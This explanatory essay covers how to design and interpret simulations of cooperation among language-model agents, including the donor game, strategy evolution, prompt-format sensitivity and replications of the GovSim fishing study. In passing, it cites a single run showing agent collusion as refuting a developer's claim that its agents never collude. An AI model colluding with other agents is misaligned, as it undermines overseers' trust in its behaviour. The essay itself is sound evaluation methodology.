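Selection here is weak. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible advantage only 73% of the time. If selfish users always earned 0.1 more than collective ones, their share would grow from 50% to only about 62% in ten generations and would take about 44 to reach 90% (leaving out chance and mutation). The donor game replaces half its agents every generation, strictly by rank. Ten generations there can involve far more selection than ten here, so generation counts are not comparable across designs.

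In Willis and colleagues' simulations, each user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random in every generation. This produces between two and three mutations across the population on average, so no strategy type takes over permanently. The population fluctuates around a typical mixture, and they report averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs for each game and group size.

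| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective attitude | Welfare (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably do better because some consist entirely of collective users by chance, and these groups earn so much that others copy their members. Small groups keep their advantage when selection is four times weaker or stronger, although welfare levels change. In the public goods game with groups of 64, for example, welfare is 19% under the weaker selection and 1% under the stronger.

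The averages are convincing evidence of where this process tends to go, but weaker evidence of where any one run will be. In the shared resource game with groups of 64, selfish Claude users make up 38% of the population and selfish GPT users 29%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. If those errors are calculated across the 100 runs, each share has a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs, even after averaging over 100 generations, so different models could easily lead in different runs.

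These simulations run for far more generations than the donor game. The 1.2 million generations in the table took a few hours on a server with 32 virtual processors, after a day or two spent generating the strategies. At the donor game's 2024 price of about $1.02 per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would cost about $1.2 million.

But no new strategies can appear in those 2,000 generations. A user who copies a peer draws a fresh strategy from the same fixed library, and no model rewrites the strategies, so they never improve, lose their safeguards or drift. The simulation shows only how six combinations of model and attitude compete over the long run. Willis and colleagues say the analysis shows which mixtures attract the population, not how quickly a real deployment would reach them.

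A compromise would have the model keep rewriting the strategies but use code to play the games. Most calls to the model in the donor game are for donation decisions. If the model wrote each strategy and then translated it into code, a run of 100 generations would need 1,212 calls, two for each of 606 strategies, instead of many thousands. The code might not behave exactly as the model would when following the same strategy, so a researcher would first need to compare the two on a sample of decisions.

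### More runs or longer runs

A fixed budget pays for a roughly fixed total number of generations, so adding runs makes each run shorter. At 2024 prices, 1,000 generations of the donor game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $1,020. The best way to divide them among runs depends on the claim, as the two-state society shows. In the table, every run starts cooperative, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

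| Design | Cooperative ten generations after the start | Cooperative in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of 10 generations | 62% ± 5 points | Not observed |
| 20 runs of 50 generations | 62% ± 11 points | About 20% ± 9 points, from the last generation |
| 1 run of 1,000 generations | A single yes or no | About 17% ± 7 points |

Neighbouring generations in the long run are so alike that about 32 of them give only as much information as one independent observation. The long run is still the only one of the three designs that directly estimates the long-run share without bias from the starting state.

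If the rates are constant, runs and generations are partly interchangeable. Fifty generations of a cooperative society give the same information about the collapse rate whether they come from one run or from ten. The hundred short runs would include about 40 collapses, enough for a fair estimate of that rate. But they would include only about two recoveries, because few societies collapse early enough to recover before the run ends. The long-run share depends on both rates, so it would help to start some of the short runs in the collapsed state, where more recoveries could be observed.

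In other cases, extra generations and extra runs cannot replace each other. A run has only one founding generation, so even a run of 10,000 generations gives one observation of whether newly written founders lead to cooperation. To estimate how often they do, a researcher needs more runs. But if safeguards take 30 generations to erode, a thousand runs of ten generations will all end before the collapse.

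When both questions matter, the researcher can divide the budget. With 1,000 generations, 40 runs could each last ten generations, and ten of them could then continue to generation 70. The researcher should pick those ten at random from all 40, including any that have collapsed, since continuing only the most interesting runs would bias any estimate of what usually happens later. A researcher who ends every run at its first collapse will never observe a recovery and may mistake a temporary collapse for a permanent one.

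## Which claims a set of runs can support

The sentence "this model's agents cooperate" can express at least five claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | What it takes |
|---|---|
| The model's agents can sustain cooperation | One sound run |
| They usually do | Enough runs to show a success rate above one half |
| They reliably do | Enough runs to show a high success rate, such as 95%, in all the circumstances the claim covers |
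| They do so more than another model's agents | Enough runs of both models under the same conditions |
| The model itself is the cause | Evidence that the difference remains when prompts and other incidental settings change |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed strong cooperation in three of Vallinder and Hughes's five donor-game runs. This shows that they can do so but don't always, and it doesn't settle the other claims.

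### What one run can establish

One run in which a society keeps giving generously for many generations is enough to show that the model's agents can sustain cooperation under those settings, however many other runs fail. Luck is a poor explanation for such a run, because cooperation has to survive each group of newcomers. But the run has to be sound. For example, the software must not count unreadable answers as gifts, and the run must last long enough for the cooperation to count as sustained.

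One run can also refute a universal claim, such as that agents always cooperate or that they never do. This is the best defence of small studies, and it matters for safety because one sound run with collusion refutes a developer's claim that its agents never collude. Selective reporting doesn't invalidate such findings. If a researcher publishes only the best of 20 runs, that run still shows that success is possible, but an estimate of how often runs succeed would be worthless.

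Readers tend to take simulation results as descriptions of what agents normally do. "Claude's agents cooperate" sounds like a general claim, just as "dogs bark" does, and some accounts of the donor game described the results that way. Researchers can reply that better wording, such as "cooperation grew in three of five runs", would fix this, and that even one run is some evidence of a tendency.

It is some evidence, but not much. Suppose every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the experiment. After one success in one run, the probability that the rate is above one half is

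∫ 2*p* d*p* = 0.75,

with the integral running from 1/2 to 1. After five successes in five runs it is 98%, but after three successes in five it is only 66%. Three successes in five runs are therefore weaker evidence that a model's societies usually cooperate than one success in a single run.

### Reliability and comparisons

A claim of reliability needs a standard, ideally one the researcher sets in advance. Showing a success rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, takes 59 runs without a failure. People also expect something reliable to keep working when circumstances change a little, so a society that cooperates only under one exact wording of the instructions is hardly reliable, even if it never fails under that wording.

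Comparisons between models can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Zúñiga Bolívar asked models for prisoner's dilemma strategies in three ways. The default prompt described the game directly, the "prose" prompt disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which cooperative agents took over, starting from a balanced population without noise.

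| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49% | 49% | 42% | 53% |
| Prose | 48% | 47% | 43% | 45% |
| Refine | 39% | 47% | 40% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 Mini leads Claude by 31 points with the refine prompt and trails it by 3 points with the prose prompt. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have reported a large difference between the models or none, depending on the prompt.

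Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome. But two of the three providers have only one model each in the study, so it can't separate the provider's effect from the model's. He also notes that OpenAI's model came last in the donor game but first in this study, and suggests that model generation matters too. It may, but the game, the prompts and the selection method also changed.

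### From a decline to a culture that erodes cooperation

All five GPT-4o runs of the donor game declined. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o's culture erodes cooperation, but that conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The agents became less cooperative, and not merely poorer.
2. Runs with these settings usually decline.
3. The decline comes from what one generation passes to the next.
4. The decline lasts.
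5. It would also happen with other reasonable prompts.
6. The model is responsible, and not the rules of the game.

The agents probably did become less cooperative, because their printed strategies also became meaner.

There is also fair evidence that runs with these settings usually decline. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, five falls in a row would happen only about 3% of the time.

Inheritance is a likely cause of the change in giving. The founding generation offers a natural comparison because its agents wrote their strategies without advice, and if every later generation had done the same, giving would have stayed near the founders' level on average. But only the rewriting of advice is the model's own contribution, and the donor game lacked a neutral control, such as the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of who survives.

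Ten generations are too few to show that the decline lasts. There is also little evidence on other prompts. Vallinder and Hughes varied the value of gifts, and Vallinder tried giving agents a cooperative personality, but neither test shows how rewording the instructions would affect the results.

Some of Claude's societies grew more generous under the same rules, so the rules do not force generosity to decline. They may still contribute to a decline because they rank agents by wealth, and GPT-4o's agents might behave differently if whole groups competed and the richest group survived. The runs therefore support the narrower claim that GPT-4o's societies tended to become less generous over ten generations under these rules and prompts.

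### The same persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much prompts can matter. In its experiment, two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Both copies had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a small table, and ran each version 30 times per model.

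GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bulleted list, a drop of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The paragraph, list and table are not worded identically, but the wording is unlikely to explain the drop, because the table uses nearly the same phrases as the list and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time with it.

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed programs: one always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one played tit-for-tat. The table below shows how many percentage points cooperation changed by when the persona changed from a paragraph to another format. The figures for fixed programs are averages over the four.

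| Model | List, against fixed programs | List, against a copy | Table, against fixed programs | Table, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Playing against a copy did not change the size of the effect consistently, even within one model. For the list, it enlarged the effect in three model families and reduced it in the fourth, DeepSeek. An enlargement makes sense because one agent's defection can provoke the other's, so a slightly greater readiness to defect can grow over ten rounds. But for the table, playing against a copy greatly reduced the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude.

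The comparison may also not isolate the effect of interaction. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier position paper by the same researchers, reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph when its opponent always cooperated. This is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so the agents with the table must have defected from the first round. Against a copy of themselves, they nearly always cooperated. The first round has no history to react to, so the prompts in the two settings probably differed in some other way. For example, the histories call the other player "opponent" in one setting and "other agent" in the other.

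The most important result for comparing models doesn't depend on this. Changing the paragraph to a list lowered cooperation between copies by 75 points for GPT-5.2 and by 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Because that shifted the gap between the two models by 74 points, no single number can describe how much more cooperative one is than the other.

Other changes to the prompts mattered less. Describing the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points but hardly affected Claude or DeepSeek. Presenting the history of play differently changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation replied to and shared one another's posts. Rewriting the agents' personas from lists into prose reduced the share of contacts between like-minded agents by 5 points for GPT-5.2 and raised it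 by 7 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

One can reasonably treat the format of a persona as part of the agent and accept that behaviour depends on it, but the finding is then about GPT-5.2 with a certain paragraph, which few readers would care about. Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for judging whether a change has a meaningful counterpart in what the simulation represents. A result that depends on who is connected to whom in a social network applies only to certain networks. They call a result "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on bullet points.

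Neither simulation has generations. In the donor game, newcomers write their own strategies, so the effect of the original wording might fade. But their prompts include the survivors' strategies, so an accident of wording could also spread.

### Sampling prompts as well as runs

Testing both formats matters more here than adding runs. Judging by the interval that Ye and colleagues report, five runs of each format would probably have been enough to detect GPT-5.2's drop. But 3,000 runs with only the paragraph would have given a very precise estimate of about 98% without showing that a list produces 23%.

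Extra runs of one wording do not reduce the error caused by variation between wordings, and the same problem arises with Zúñiga Bolívar's strategy libraries. If the standard deviation is 20 points between wordings and 35 points between runs of the same wording, a hundred runs of one wording give a standard error of 20 points, while two runs each of 50 wordings give 4.5.

GPT-5.2 played 90 games in three differently worded formats, which gives only three observations of how a format affects cooperation. Its average cooperation across the three formats is 73%, but if they are treated as a random sample of possible formats, the 95% interval for the average over all such formats runs from 0% to 100%.

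Collecting more data from one set-up can make a confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated studies in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. With one judge and one prompt, 95% intervals from 100 comparisons contained the average over all the judges and prompts roughly as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

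How much the prompt matters depends on the task. Messing also gave models a standard multiple-choice test with four wordings of the instructions, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt, but 4% of the variance in how many ideas they produce. It is hard to know in advance how much the prompt will matter in a cooperation game, so Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies everything likely to vary in use.

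For the donor game, a researcher could write roughly 20 versions of the instructions before seeing any results, then run each version a few times with every model. Using the same versions for every model also makes the comparison paired. The agents' names should vary too. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that nearly all models judge donors partly by the gender and cultural background their names suggest, and even more by the context of the interaction.

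The prompt versions have to describe the same task. Messing left out a fifth wording of the multiple-choice test because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before giving one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%. Similarly, a donor game prompt that doesn't mention that gifts double would describe a different game.

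Testing many versions costs money, and a small laboratory can't vary everything. In their position paper, Ye and colleagues therefore recommend modest checks when a simulation is used only to suggest a hypothesis, stronger ones when it is used to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it informs policy. They also recommend focusing on the choices most likely to affect the claim. For a claim about cooperation, these would include the persona and the description of the game.

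### What published studies leave out

Other researchers can vary a prompt only if they know what it was. The ODD+LLM standard by Downes and colleagues adds fields to an established format for describing simulations. These fields record how the software builds each prompt, what it does with unreadable answers, the number of runs, and whether the reported variation is between runs or between agents.

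A review of 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026 assessed whether someone could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked materials without guessing. For 37% of the papers that could be scored on this point, the number of runs was impossible to determine, so a reader can't tell whether "the agents cooperated" describes one run or a hundred. None of the 28 fully specified its main call to the language model, and 93% did not report how often the model's answers were unreadable. One person did all the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a missing run count is fairly easy to recognise.

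In Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an answer that is still unreadable after one retry counts as defection. A persona format that made answers harder to read would therefore make agents appear less cooperative.

Downes and colleagues also rebuilt the naming game from *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each run, 24 agents repeatedly met in pairs and chose between the letters M and Q, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent with no history chose M 68% of the time. Yet the group settled on M in only seven of 20 runs (35%).

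Downes and colleagues attribute this reversal to chance, and the interval for the true rate, 18% to 57%, does include an even split. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole gap between individuals and groups. If 68% of groups settled on M, seven or fewer of 20 runs would end that way in only about one experiment in 400. Twenty runs are therefore enough to show that groups don't simply inherit the preference of a single agent, but too few to show that they prefer Q.

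They then changed one design choice at a time. Six changes, such as presenting the history as a narrative or pairing the agents differently, gave between 30% and 55%, too close to the original 35% to tell apart with 20 runs. The seventh told the model that it was playing the game, whereas the original study had asked it to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. All 20 groups then settled on M, about three times as fast. Single agents without a history chose M only 59% of the time under this wording, less often than before, so testing agents alone would not have predicted the change.

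The original paper mentions the observer role, so the seventh version is based on a misreading that a careless reader might make. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether groups share a convention in every run, while both believing they had run the same experiment.

### Repeating the fishing experiment

The most extensively replicated simulation of agent cooperation is GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Several teams have independently repeated it, although it has no generations. Five agents share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, after which the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit of 100. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month forever, but if each takes 20, the lake is empty after a month. In the original study, only the most powerful models ever sustained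 the resource for the full 12 months, and even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs across the study's scenarios.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario three times with each of eight original models. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in every run, while the other six models emptied the lake within two months. All eight matched the original study's verdicts. Three successes in three runs are weak evidence for any one model, since its true success rate could be as low as 29%. But agreement on all eight is good evidence that the overall pattern wasn't luck. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the original results.

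Curvo and colleagues reused the original code with repairs, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the result depends on the prompts. Another of their experiments addresses that by keeping the game's mathematics but replacing the lake with a shared house, where rubbish builds up and agents must spend effort removing it. Of 11 models, three survived every run of the fishing version, compared with eight in the rubbish version. GPT-4o-mini's agents each took 20 tons of fish in the first month of every fishing run, yet they kept the house livable for all 12 months. A researcher who knew only the fishing result might have concluded that these agents couldn't cooperate.

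(The number of runs behind these results is unclear. Curvo and colleagues write that their new experiments used five runs per model, but they report some survival rates as 0.3, which is possible with three runs and not with five.)

Mixed groups behaved as if there were a threshold in the number of DeepSeek-V3 agents. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in every run, and groups of two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents always collapsed in the first month. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the outcome varied between runs. One lasted 12 months, and the other two ended after three and four months.

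A third team, Silverio et al. (2026), found in *Reproducibility Study* that several newer small models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also sustained the resource. This refutes the original general claim that only the largest models succeed, but it doesn't contradict the results behind that claim, which came from models available in 2024.

Replicating an effect does not confirm the explanation for it. In the original study, agents did much better when their prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The improvement was attributed to this moral principle, known as universalisation. Curvo and colleagues confirmed the improvement, with GPT-4o-mini lasting 12 months instead of one. But the added sentence also told agents the largest catch that would not shrink the stock. Silverio et al. compared different kinds of advice and found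 that most of the benefit came from such numbers and little from the principle.
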